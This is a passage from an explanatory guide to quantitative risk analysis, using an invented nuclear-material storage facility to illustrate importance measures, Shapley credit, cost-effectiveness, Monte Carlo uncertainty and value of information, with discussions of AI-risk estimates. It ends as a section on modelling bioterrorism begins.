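| Locks | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 |
| Monitoring | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
| Both | 0.00025 | 0.0002 | 0.00045 | 0.00095 |

The separate reductions add up to 0.0012, but the two measures together remove only 0.00095. The difference of 0.00025 is the probability of a catastrophe on Route A that either measure alone would have prevented, which is counted twice when the reductions are added.

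Reductions add up when the measures act on different routes. If vetting halved the number of attempts by employees, it would lower the risk by 0.0002 a year with or without the new locks, and the two measures together would lower it by 0.0007.

Two measures that block alternative ways of doing the same thing can also achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects. In the fault tree for access, a thief gets inside with a forged badge or through a gap in the patrols. Unforgeable badges would remove 0.00025 catastrophes a year from Route A, and closing the gap would remove 0.0006. Doing both would remove the whole 0.001, which is 0.00015 more than the sum, because some thieves could have used either way in and only the two measures together stop them. If attackers can switch freely between two equally good routes, an analyst who tests interventions one at a time would reject both,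 because blocking one route achieves nothing unless the other is blocked too.

An analyst with only a handful of interventions to compare can easily avoid this mistake by calculating the total for every combination. Five interventions have 32 combinations and ten have 1,024, which a computer can calculate quickly if the tree is small. The analyst still has to enter new branch probabilities for combinations in which one intervention changes how well another works.

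### Four importance measures

A nuclear plant has thousands of components, and nobody can propose and cost an improvement to each. Engineers use importance measures to rank them instead. The standard measures are all simple functions of how the total risk R depends on one branch probability q. Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, write the total as

R = aq + b,

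where aq is the risk from every route through the branch and b is the risk from all the others. For outsiders' access, q is 0.1, a is 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.01, and b is Route B's 0.0004. For staying undetected, q is 0.5, a is 0.0014/0.5 = 0.0028, and b is zero.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning | Outsiders' access | Staying undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum | a | Change in risk per unit change in q | 0.01 | 0.0028 |
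| Fussell-Vesely | aq / (aq + b) | Share of the risk that passes through the branch | 0.71 | 1 |
| Risk achievement worth | (a + b) / (aq + b) | Factor by which risk rises if q becomes 1 | 7.4 | 2 |
| Risk reduction worth | (aq + b) / b | Factor by which risk falls if q becomes 0 | 3.5 | Infinite |

The Birnbaum measure and risk achievement worth rank access first, and the other two rank detection first. Such disagreements are common. According to *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025), each measure in the literature gives a different ranking. Fussell-Vesely and risk reduction worth are an exception. They always rank branches in the same order because risk reduction worth equals 1/(1 − Fussell-Vesely).

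The rankings differ because the measures are for different decisions. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) recommended risk reduction worth for choosing what to improve, and risk achievement worth for choosing what to maintain. If the facility's locks stopped working, the total would rise to 0.0104 catastrophes a year. If all detection stopped, the total would only double, to 0.0028, because detection already fails half the time. The manager should therefore take most care to maintain the present locks, even though halving detection failures would reduce the risk more than halving lock failures would.

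Borgonovo and Smith (2012), in *Importance measures with finite changes*, match the Birnbaum measure to small changes, and risk achievement worth and risk reduction worth to drastic ones. If the other probabilities in an event tree stay fixed, the total is a linear function of any single branch's probability, so multiplying the Birnbaum measure by a change of any size gives the exact effect, which is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 for the locks and 0.0028 × 0.25 = 0.0007 for the monitoring. The Fussell-Vesely measure gives the same answers from the percentage cut, since halving a branch's probability removes half its share of the risk. Neither measure is exact when two branches on the same route change at once.

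### How importance measures mislead

Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta (2018), in *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications*, show that risk achievement worth can't exceed 1/q, where q is the probability that a barrier fails, so an unreliable barrier can never get a high score. The chance of staying undetected is 0.5, so that step can score at most 2. The last fork at the facility, whether a release becomes a catastrophe, has a probability of 0.05 and scores 20. Yet halving either probability would halve the total risk, because all the risk passes through both steps. A manager who spent money in order of risk achievement worth would neglect the barriers that fail most often, which may well be the easiest to improve.

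A barrier's risk achievement worth can also rise as the barrier gets better. The new locks lower the total from 0.0014 to 0.0009 but raise the risk achievement worth of access from 7.4 to 11.6. Suppose the manager instead kept the old locks and added an inner door that stopped half of the thieves who got past them. The total would again be 0.0009, but the risk achievement worth of the old locks would fall to 6. The difference matters because a complete failure of the locks would mean 0.0104 catastrophes a year without the inner door and 0.0054 with it. Vrbanić and colleagues regard a rise in the score as a sign that a facility relies too heavily on one barrier. They also point out that an added barrier can be quite unreliable and still achieve the same reduction, as the inner door does here.

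Importance measures that compare a branch with the total risk change when other parts of the model change, even if the branch itself doesn't. Laitonen and Niemelä, who work for Finland's nuclear regulator, illustrate this with water flowing through a pipe, a valve and a pump in a row. The pump fails with probability 0.01, the valve with probability 0.0001 and the pipe with probability 0.00001. Adding a second valve and pump alongside the originals reduces the system's failure probability from 0.0101 to 0.0000211. The pipe's failure probability stays the same, but its Fussell-Vesely importance rises from 0.1% to 47% and its risk achievement worth from 99 to 47,400, so someone who saw only the new scores might think the pipe had become less reliable.

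Laitonen and Niemelä recommend plotting each component's failure probability against its Birnbaum importance instead. The pipe's Birnbaum importance is 1 before and after, so it doesn't move on the plot. The product of the two numbers is the risk that passes through the component, and the two suggest different remedies. A high failure probability calls for a better component, and a high Birnbaum importance calls for a backup. They also show that anyone who knows the failure probability can calculate risk achievement worth from Fussell-Vesely:

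risk achievement worth = 1 + FV × (1/q − 1).

For access, the value is 1 + 0.714 × 9 = 7.4. If both scores are reported, readers can therefore mistake them for two pieces of evidence, although the second adds no information once q is known.

Initiating events need separate treatment because they have frequencies instead of probabilities. Calculating their risk achievement worth would mean setting the frequency to 1, and the result would depend on the unit of time. Outsiders make two attempts a year at the facility, so setting the frequency to one a year would halve the risk from Route A instead of showing a worst case. Setting it to one a month would multiply that risk by six.

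In December 1999 the NRC asked its independent safety advisers to evaluate the importance measures it was considering for use in regulation. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), replied that it is best to calculate how much each option would change the risk. Importance measures are for cases where this is hard, such as deciding which of a plant's many components need special treatment. The committee listed three limitations:

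- Engineers usually score components one at a time, but a decision may affect a whole group. A hundred valves that each carry 0.1% of the risk might all look negligible and together carry up to 10%.
- The scores depend on the scope of the model. At the facility, adding the delivery trucks lowers the Fussell-Vesely importance of access from 71% to 53%, and its risk achievement worth from 7.4 to 5.7. The Birnbaum importance stays at 0.01.
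- The thresholds are arbitrary. Some users rated a component as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance was above 0.005 and its risk achievement worth above 2, and others used different numbers. Nobody knew how these choices related to the frequency of accidents.

For a small event tree with few proposed interventions, the committee's first preference is easy to follow, and importance measures are mainly useful for suggesting which interventions to propose.

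A high score, like any probability taken from past records, doesn't show what an intervention would do to the branch. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* notes that fault trees exclude confounding by treating their basic events as independent. It calculates its own measures from P(y | do(x)), which helps when a shared cause, such as the type of storage site in the earlier example, affects both the barrier and the outcome.

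### The hardest step for the attacker

Another way to rank the steps is by how likely they are to stop an attacker. The surprisal of an event with probability p is −ln p, which is zero for a certainty and grows as the event becomes less likely. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the surprisals of the steps on a route add up to the surprisal of the whole. Normalised surprisal is each step's share of that sum:

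−ln pᵢ / Σ(−ln pⱼ).

| Step on Route A | Probability | Surprisal | Normalised surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access gained | 0.1 | 2.30 | 30% |
| Material made usable | 0.2 | 1.61 | 21% |
| Undetected until use | 0.5 | 0.69 | 9% |
| Release becomes catastrophe | 0.05 | 3.00 | 39% |
| All four | 0.0005 | 7.60 | 100% |

Halving any of the four probabilities adds 0.69 to the total surprisal and halves the risk from the route. The fact that access accounts for 30% of the difficulty and detection for only 9% is therefore not a reason to spend the money on locks. Monitoring reduces the total risk more than the locks do because it also works on Route B, which this calculation leaves out. The hardest step may be a poor place to spend money if the cheap improvements there have already been made.

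The ranking also depends on how the analyst divides the route into steps. The 0.1 for access is the product of 0.5 for getting inside the fence and 0.2 for opening the vault. If the analyst treated these as separate steps, their shares would be 9% and 21%. The shares would still add up to 30%, but access would no longer stand out.

Normalised surprisal is better for finding the steps where a new tool could help attackers most. Making a step with probability p certain multiplies the risk from its route by 1/p, and −ln p is the logarithm of that factor. An AI system that let any outsider through the locks would make Route A ten times as dangerous, but one that made every thief undetectable would only double the risk. For a step that every route shares, 1/p is the risk achievement worth, so both measures show which existing difficulties most need protecting. To decide what to improve, the analyst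 still has to calculate the effect of each improvement.

### Sharing the credit

Once the facility has both the new locks and the new monitoring, how much of the reduction each one achieved depends on which came first. The locks prevent 0.0005 catastrophes a year if they come first and 0.00025 if they come second. The monitoring prevents 0.0007 if it comes first and 0.00045 if second.

The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average over all possible orders. The locks get (0.0005 + 0.00025)/2 = 0.000375 and the monitoring gets (0.0007 + 0.00045)/2 = 0.000575, which add up to the full 0.00095. With n interventions there are n! orders, and the formula is

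φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ (risk just before i joins − risk just after),

with one term in the sum for each order.

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the credit that has all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, interventions that always have the same effect get equal shares, an intervention that never changes anything gets nothing, and shares calculated for separate parts of the risk can be added together. The last property can be used to check the figures above. On Route A the two measures have identical effects and together remove 0.00075, so each gets 0.000375. On Route B only the monitoring has an effect, so it gets another 0.0002.

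*Shapley values* (2019) argues that people should also use these shares to choose between projects. In one example, two donors have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a project worth 15 units of benefit, or each can fund a separate one worth 10. If both support the joint project, all 15 units would be lost without either donor's gift. Each donor therefore prefers it to a separate project worth 10, although the two separate projects would produce 20 units in total. The Shapley value credits each donor with 7.5 units for the joint project, which correctly ranks it below the separate ones.

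The example works because both donors are still free to choose. If one has already given $1,000 to the joint project and can't take it back, the other can add 15 units by joining in or 10 by going elsewhere. Comparing 7.5 with 10 would then lead the second donor to choose the worse option. For the same reason, a manager who already has the new locks should expect the monitoring to remove 0.00045 catastrophes a year, not its Shapley value of 0.000575. If the manager controls both purchases, comparing the totals for each combination is simpler. Shapley values are more useful afterwards, such as when two departments have to report what they achieved without claiming the same reduction twice.

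The shares also depend on who counts as a separate contributor. In another of the essay's examples, an Indian state spends $60 million and vaccinates 30% of its ten million people. A charity then spends $100,000 on reminders, which raises coverage to 35%. If the government is a single contributor, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations at $0.40 each. If the government consists of ten agencies that are all necessary, the charity's credit falls to about 45,000 vaccinations at $2.20 each. In both cases the reminders led to 500,000 extra vaccinations at $0.20 each, which is the cost a donor needs to know when deciding whether to fund them.

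### Attributing a rise in risk

Analysts can use the same method to explain why a risk went up. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model the harm from a type of cyber attack as the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes, times the chance of success, times the damage per success. They calculate Shapley values for the logarithm of the total. Multiplying a factor by k adds ln k to that logarithm whatever the other factors are, so the order in which the factors are changed no longer matters, and each factor's share is the logarithm of the multiple by which it increased.

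Suppose an AI tool multiplies the number of attackers by 1.5, the chance of success by 2 and the damage per successful attack by 1.2, but doesn't change the number of attempts per attacker. The total harm rises by a factor of 3.6.

| Factor | Multiplied by | Logarithm | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 1.5 | 0.41 | 32% |
| Attempts per attacker | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Chance of success | 2 | 0.69 | 54% |
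| Damage per success | 1.2 | 0.18 | 14% |

If a factor falls, the logarithm of its multiplier is negative, and so is its share. Murray and colleagues therefore divide by the sum of the absolute values of the logarithms, so the absolute values of the shares add up to 100%. For example, multipliers of 4, 2 and 0.5 give shares of 50%, 25% and −25%.

These shares describe where the rise came from, but they don't rank the remedies. Halving the attempts per attacker would still halve the harm, even though that factor had no part in the increase. The method also depends on the risk being a single product. When several routes add up to the total, the order can matter again, even in logarithms. The method also can't handle a measure that eliminates the risk, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

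### Cost per unit of risk removed

None of these rankings includes cost. PTC, a maker of engineering software, warns in its documentation that a slight improvement to a turbine blade is likely to cost much more than a better O-ring, and that improvements to any component usually get more expensive as development goes on. For this reason, it advises using importance measures only as guides.

To include cost, the analyst divides an intervention's annual cost by the number of catastrophes it prevents per year. Suppose the facility's locks would cost $1 million a year and the monitoring $1.75 million.

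| Purchase | Cost per year | Catastrophes prevented per year | Cost per catastrophe prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks alone | $1 million | 0.0005 | $2 billion |
| Monitoring alone | $1.75 million | 0.0007 | $2.5 billion |
| Both | $2.75 million | 0.00095 | $2.9 billion |
| Monitoring, with locks already in place | $1.75 million | 0.00045 | $3.9 billion |
| Locks, with monitoring already in place | $1 million | 0.00025 | $4 billion |

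If the owners are willing to pay up to $3 billion to prevent one catastrophe, they should not buy both measures. Each measure meets that limit when the analyst assesses it separately, and so does the pair, but once the locks are in place, the monitoring costs $3.9 billion for each further catastrophe it prevents. The average for the pair is within the limit only because the locks are such good value. The analyst therefore has to judge whichever measure comes second by what it adds.

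A measure that costs more per catastrophe prevented can still be the better one to buy. The locks cost less per catastrophe prevented than the monitoring, but with a fixed budget of $1.75 million, the owners would prevent more by spending all of it on the monitoring. A safer method is to compare the net benefit of every combination, which is the value of the catastrophes prevented minus the cost. On that basis, the locks alone are best if preventing a catastrophe is worth between $2 billion and $3.75 billion, the monitoring alone is best between $3.75 billion and $4 billion, and buying both is best above that.

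Many measures can be bought in larger or smaller amounts, so the budget has to be divided among them. If every halving of a given branch always cost the same, the whole budget for a single route should go to the branch with the cheapest halvings. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' argument for spreading a large budget over several layers depends on costs that rise as a layer improves. They suggest assuming a particular curve for each layer. As a simple example, suppose spending m million dollars divides one layer's probability by 1 + m and another's by 1 + m/3. The first layer is the better buy until it has received $2 million, and any further money should be split equally between the two. A budget of $1 million should all go to the first layer. A budget of $6 million should be split into $4 million for the first layer and $2 million for the second, which divides the risk by 5 × 1.67 = 8.3, compared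 with 7 if the first layer got everything.

The order of adoption still matters when the owners have decided to buy everything. Suppose the facility can install only one measure a year. In the year when only one is in place, the risk is 0.0009 with the locks and 0.0007 with the monitoring. Starting with the monitoring prevents an extra 0.0002 expected catastrophes and costs $750,000 more that year, or $3.75 billion per catastrophe prevented. Owners who value preventing a catastrophe at more than $4 billion should therefore start with the monitoring, even though the locks cost less per catastrophe prevented.

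## Carrying uncertainty through to the ranking

The choice between locks and monitoring depended on whether preventing a catastrophe is worth $3.75 billion or $4 billion. Nobody knows the facility's branch probabilities that precisely. If the chance that a release becomes a catastrophe were 0.005 instead of 0.05, every cost per catastrophe prevented would be ten times as high, though the locks would still be better value than the monitoring.

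An analyst can get the tree's numbers or structure wrong, or leave out routes entirely. Giving each number a range deals only with errors in the numbers. Better locks cut the facility's risk by 36% in the original tree and by 26% once the analyst adds the delivery trucks. If one in nine of the outsiders' attempts becomes a hijacking, the locks don't cut the risk at all. No range around the 0.1 for access would have produced that last result, because the original tree had no fork for thieves who switch to hijacking.

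An analyst who is unsure of the tree's structure can calculate the result for each plausible tree and report the results side by side. A weighted average hides whether the best intervention depends on which tree is right. Routes to catastrophe that the tree omits need an explicit allowance, such as the one or two percentage points that Carlsmith added. Jackson and colleagues note that people dispute both the structure and the numbers for catastrophic AI risks, and that analysts usually convey this by describing several scenarios instead of calculating. They also note that engineers can specify most of a reactor's failures in advance but nobody can do this for advanced AI, which is a reason for a larger allowance.

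### Monte Carlo propagation

Monte Carlo simulation carries uncertainty about the inputs through to the total by calculating the tree many times with different numbers.

1. Give each input a probability distribution instead of a single value.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution, drawing related inputs together.
3. Calculate the total risk with those values.
4. Calculate it again with each intervention in place, and record how much risk the intervention removes.
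5. Repeat this thousands of times.
6. Sort the totals. The middle one is the median, and the values 5% and 95% of the way up the list give a 90% range. The sum of the totals divided by the number of draws is the mean.

Here are four possible draws for the facility's original two routes, comparing the locks with vetting that halves the number of attempts by employees. Probabilities not shown keep their earlier values.

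| Outsiders' attempts per year | Employees' attempts per year | Chance a release becomes a catastrophe | Total risk per year | Removed by locks | Removed by vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0012 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.0076 | 0.003 | 0.0008 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00055 | 0.000075 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.00018 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 |

The highest total is 42 times the lowest, but the locks remove more risk than the vetting in three of the four draws.

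For an input that could be wrong by a large factor, analysts often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the input follows a bell curve. Suppose a route's risk is the product of four independent inputs, each with a 90% chance of lying within a factor of 10 of its median. The logarithm of each input then has a standard deviation of ln 10 / 1.645 = 1.40. Multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms, and the variances of independent quantities add up, so the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of

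√(4 × 1.40²) = 2.80.

If four independent inputs each have a 90% range that extends a factor of 10 either way, their product has twice the spread of one input on a log scale, so its 90% range extends a factor of 10² = 100 either way. The factor would be 10,000 if the inputs were perfectly correlated. It is smaller here because four independent inputs are rarely all far too high or all far too low.

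The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Here that factor is e^3.92, or about 50. The mean is so much higher than the median because a value ten times the median raises the average far more than a value one-tenth of the median lowers it. About 92% of draws fall below the mean, and the highest 5% of draws contribute 88% of the mean. With 10,000 draws, the standard error of the simulated mean is about half the mean, and reducing it to 5% of the mean takes a million draws.

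To estimate how many catastrophes an intervention will prevent on average, the analyst needs the mean, not the median, which is the value that the true figure is equally likely to be above or below. When inputs are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means. The facility's total of 0.0014 a year is therefore the right expected frequency if every number in the tree is a mean, but it is too low if the experts gave medians of skewed distributions like these.

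A lognormal distribution can produce draws above 1, which are impossible as probabilities. Five percent of the draws will be above 1 if a branch probability has a median of 0.1 and a 90% range from 0.01 to 1. Replacing those draws with 1 lowers the branch's mean from 0.27 to 0.21, and the mean product of four such branches from 0.005 to 0.0019. The factor of 50 therefore applies to frequencies and very small probabilities. For a branch such as staying undetected, at 0.5, a beta distribution is better because it stays between 0 and 1.

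### The "Dissolving AI Risk" dispute

The essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* used this kind of simulation to argue that people who worry about AI overestimate the danger. It was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. The fund estimated about a 15% chance of catastrophe if someone builds artificial general intelligence, and said that an estimate as low as 3% would change its plans considerably.

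For the essay, 42 people from online communities estimated six conditional probabilities modelled on Carlsmith's. Their average answers multiplied to 18.7%. The author then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one person's answer at random for each condition and multiplied the six. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to study why nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations.

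About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. As in any conjunctive model, one low answer is enough to make the product small. For example, four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% multiply to 1.3%. The essay's headline estimate was 1.6%.

That figure is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, the analyst converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability. The simple mean of the same simulated risks was 9.65%, six times as high.

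Readers objected that if each simulated risk is a way the world might be, the overall probability of catastrophe is the simple mean of those risks. One pointed out that the simulations gave a 7.6% chance that the risk was above 35%. Those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35 = 2.7% to the probability of catastrophe, which is more than 1.6%. Another reader imagined a bet whose chance of winning was equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall chance of winning is 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. If the bet paid $80 for a win and cost $20 for a loss, anyone who relied on the 9% would turn it down, even though it gains $5 on average.

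The best argument for using the geometric mean of odds here is that it has done well in tests at combining several people's forecasts of the same event. But the result depends heavily on when the analyst takes this average. Taking it for each condition and then multiplying gives the 18.7%, while multiplying first and then taking it gives the 1.6%. The order hardly matters with simple means, which multiply to 9.74% across the six conditions, almost the same as the simulated mean. Accounting for uncertainty therefore doesn't always produce a drop like the one from 18.7% to 1.6%.

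The simulations also combined answers from different people, which treats each person's answers on different conditions as independent. The author acknowledged that the method works badly when answers are correlated. Multiplying each person's own six answers together instead gives a simple mean of 17.3% and a geometric mean of odds of 2.3%. A few very low answers also had a large effect. When the author dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers for each condition, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

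The spread of the answers also doesn't show how likely a low-risk world is. Someone who thinks the outcome depends on a coin toss and someone who can't decide whether the danger is 1% or 99% would both answer 50%. The survey measured how much people disagree, and treating their disagreement as a distribution of possible risks requires a further assumption.

### When the ranking is firmer than the total

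On Route A, locks that halve the chance of access remove 50% of the risk, and a treatment that lowers the last branch probability by 30% removes 30%, whatever the route's other probabilities are. Even if the route's total risk is uncertain by a factor of 100, the locks rank first as long as both percentages are right. If the locks might cut access by between 10% and 70%, the treatment could be better.

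This is why the simulation compares interventions within each draw. If an analyst calculated a separate range for each intervention, the ranges would overlap almost completely, and the analyst might conclude that neither intervention is known to be better.

Some factors also cancel when interventions act on different routes. Outsiders and employees have the same chance of staying undetected and the same chance of causing a catastrophe once they release the material. Locks that halve outsiders' access and vetting that halves employees' attempts can therefore be compared using only the earlier numbers:

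- Outsiders: 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04 a year
- Employees: attempts per year × 0.8

At the assumed 0.02 attempts a year, the figure for employees is 0.016, so the locks remove more risk. The locks and the vetting remove the same amount at 0.05 attempts a year, and the vetting removes more above that rate. The vetting does better in the third row of the table of draws because employees make 0.1 attempts a year in that row.

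Suppose the other numbers are known, but the rate of employees' attempts is uncertain and follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.02 and a 90% range from 0.002 to 0.2. The true rate has a 26% chance of being above 0.05, so the locks are better in 74% of draws. But at the mean rate of 0.053, the vetting prevents 0.00053 catastrophes a year, compared with 0.0005 for the locks. The vetting is slightly better on average, even though it's probably the worse choice, because its advantage when attempts are frequent can be much larger than its disadvantage when they are rare.

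If the experts meant 0.02 as a mean, the median is 0.0075 and the vetting prevents an average of 0.0002 catastrophes a year, so the locks are clearly better. The analyst therefore has to ask the experts whether they meant a mean or a median, and should report both the average difference between two interventions and how often each one does better.

### Sensitivity analysis and the value of information

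Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs affect the result most. The simplest version moves one input from the low end of its range to the high end, keeps the others fixed, and records the change in the total. A tornado diagram charts these changes as horizontal bars, with the longest at the top. Changing one input at a time can miss effects that appear only when two inputs change together.

When an estimate is the product of independent lognormal inputs, the analyst can divide the variance of its logarithm among them. If one of two inputs is uncertain by a factor of 10 and the other by a factor of 3, the first accounts for (ln 10)² / [(ln 10)² + (ln 3)²] = 81% of that variance.

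Sensitivity analysis can also explain disagreements. In the survey for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, 14 respondents considered themselves at least marginally expert. Multiplying their answers gives an overall probability of 29.6%, compared with 18.7% for all respondents. The 14 put the probability that a dangerous AI system would go on to disempower humanity at 75.9% on average, compared with 57% for the whole group. On a log scale, that one condition accounts for 62% of the gap between the overall probabilities.

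An input can have a large effect on the total without affecting which intervention is best. For example, the chance that a release becomes a catastrophe could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the choice between locks and vetting. The analyst should therefore also find each input's switch point, the value at which a different intervention becomes best. For employees' attempts, the switch point is 0.05. If an input's switch point is far outside its plausible range, more research on that input alone is unlikely to change the ranking.

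The AI essay gives a good example of when more research is worthwhile. Suppose houses in a neighbourhood have an average fire risk of 10% a year, but the risk is 50% for those wired by one bad electrician and 1% for the rest. An owner who knows only the average might buy expensive insurance, but one who finds out who did the wiring can replace it if it's bad or save most of that money if it isn't.

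The value of information is the expected result of choosing after learning something, minus the expected result of the best choice without it. Suppose the facility's manager can afford either the locks or the vetting, at the same cost. Employees make either 0.01 attempts a year, with probability 0.8, or 0.06, with probability 0.2, which averages 0.02. The locks prevent 0.0005 catastrophes a year in both cases, while the vetting prevents 0.0001 or 0.0006. Without more information, the manager should buy the locks. With a perfect audit of the staff, the manager would switch to vetting in the second case, and the expected number prevented would be

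0.8 × 0.0005 + 0.2 × 0.0006 = 0.00052 a year.

If it made no mistakes, the audit would prevent an expected 0.00002 catastrophes a year. That is worth $60,000 a year if preventing one catastrophe is worth $3 billion. A real audit would make mistakes and be worth less.

Learning the chance that a release becomes a catastrophe would not help with this choice, but it could help the owners decide whether to buy the locks at all. At $1 million a year, the locks cost $2 billion per catastrophe prevented if that chance is 0.05, but $3.3 billion if it is 0.03, which is more than these owners would pay.

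### Searching for informative questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (2024) tried to find the questions whose answers would most change people's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees named events that would greatly change their estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening by a given year, usually 2030, 2050 or 2070. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions.

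They measured the value of each question by how much its answer would be expected to change a person's beliefs. For an event c and the final outcome U, the formula is

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U)),

where D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures the size of a change from q to p. They then divided by the highest possible score, that of a question whose answer would settle whether U happens. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1%, and thinks there is a 10% chance of an event that would raise it to 5%. If the event doesn't happen, the chance falls to 0.56%. This question scores 9.3% of the maximum.

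Eight superforecasters then rated questions from the interviews and popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites (p = 0.025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. The highest score, 6.3%, went to a question about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the websites.

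The websites' questions were a weak comparison, because users hadn't chosen them to be informative about extinction. The averages could also depend on one person. McCaslin and colleagues note that one strongly positive opinion helped a question about AI systems cutting off people's access to money, voting or housing, which both groups ranked first among the questions for 2030. The groups disagreed about other questions, such as whether anyone will have built an aligned AGI by 2070, which scored 14.7% with the experts but 0.37% with the superforecasters. Many forecasters also struggled at first to give consistent conditional probabilities, and nobody can check the first answers until 2030.

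A question can score well on this measure without helping anyone decide what to do. Large-scale deaths from AI would change people's beliefs a great deal, but too late to help choose an intervention that prevents them. The researchers also didn't require the events to be causes of extinction, so preventing a warning sign might not lower the risk. To choose interventions with these questions, an analyst would have to ask how each answer changes the expected effect of each option.

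### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Ranges for the inputs don't include the possibility that the whole calculation contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that this possibility can matter more than the calculated risk when that risk is tiny. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

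A risk report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. For example, suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

A paper by Ord and colleagues notes that an argument can fail because its theory, model or calculations are wrong. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Its designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. The paper also cites a statistical estimate that if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, they would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers.

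Their main test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, but they also examined a safety analysis of an older one, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York. That analysis estimated a risk of less than two in a billion per year that the collider would create a form of matter able to destroy the Earth. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

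The analysis did have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural bombardment by cosmic rays, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this in 2005. Their upper limit on the risk, one in a trillion per year, was lower than the original, so correcting a flaw doesn't always raise the estimate.

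Ord and colleagues considered the objection that a flaw could equally mean the risk is lower than reported. They replied that when an estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They also calculated that even if there were a 90% chance that their own argument was wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should be accepted, the overall estimate would still be about one in ten million.

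P(X | not A) is hard to estimate. A mistake in a safety argument doesn't make the catastrophe likely, and there may be no evidence for setting this probability at one in a thousand rather than one in a billion. The formula is therefore a good reason to distrust a tiny number, but it doesn't provide a reliable replacement. No argument is reliable enough by itself to justify a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability that low for a disaster caused by black holes from the Large Hadron Collider.

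Independent arguments can lower the chance of error. Mangano and Steven Giddings argued that black holes made by the collider would evaporate, and that if they didn't, they would keep their electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. Even if both arguments failed, astronomical evidence implied that the black holes would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth. Ord and colleagues considered the three arguments together much stronger than any one of them, although arguments that share a theory can all fail if that theory is wrong.

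The correction matters less when the calculated risk is larger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the facility's tree is badly wrong, in which case the true frequency would be 0.01 catastrophes a year. The expected total is 0.9 × 0.0014 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00226 a year, about 60% higher than the original 0.0014.

The effect on the ranking may be greater. If the locks have no effect on the routes that the tree leaves out, they remove 0.00045 catastrophes a year, or 20% of the new total instead of 36%. A treatment that halves the chance of a release becoming a catastrophe, whatever the route, removes 0.00113 a year. That makes it 2.5 times as effective as the locks, up from 1.4 times when the analyst trusted the tree completely.

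## Worked comparisons for deliberate epidemics and ransomware

The storage facility's numbers are invented, but researchers have published estimates for deliberate epidemics and for ransomware. One of these studies has enough detail for a reader to change one number and recalculate the total. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) asked how much the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise if AI models passed certain tests.

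### A model of epidemics caused by lone attackers

Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, modelled one narrow pathway, in which a single person or a very small group releases a virus that kills at least 10,000 people. States, larger groups and agents that don't spread from person to person would need separate models. Righetti's model has six parameters: the number of people of a given type, the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, how often such people would try, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

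The rate of attempts comes after the steps an attacker must complete, so it has to be the rate among people who could succeed, not in the whole population.

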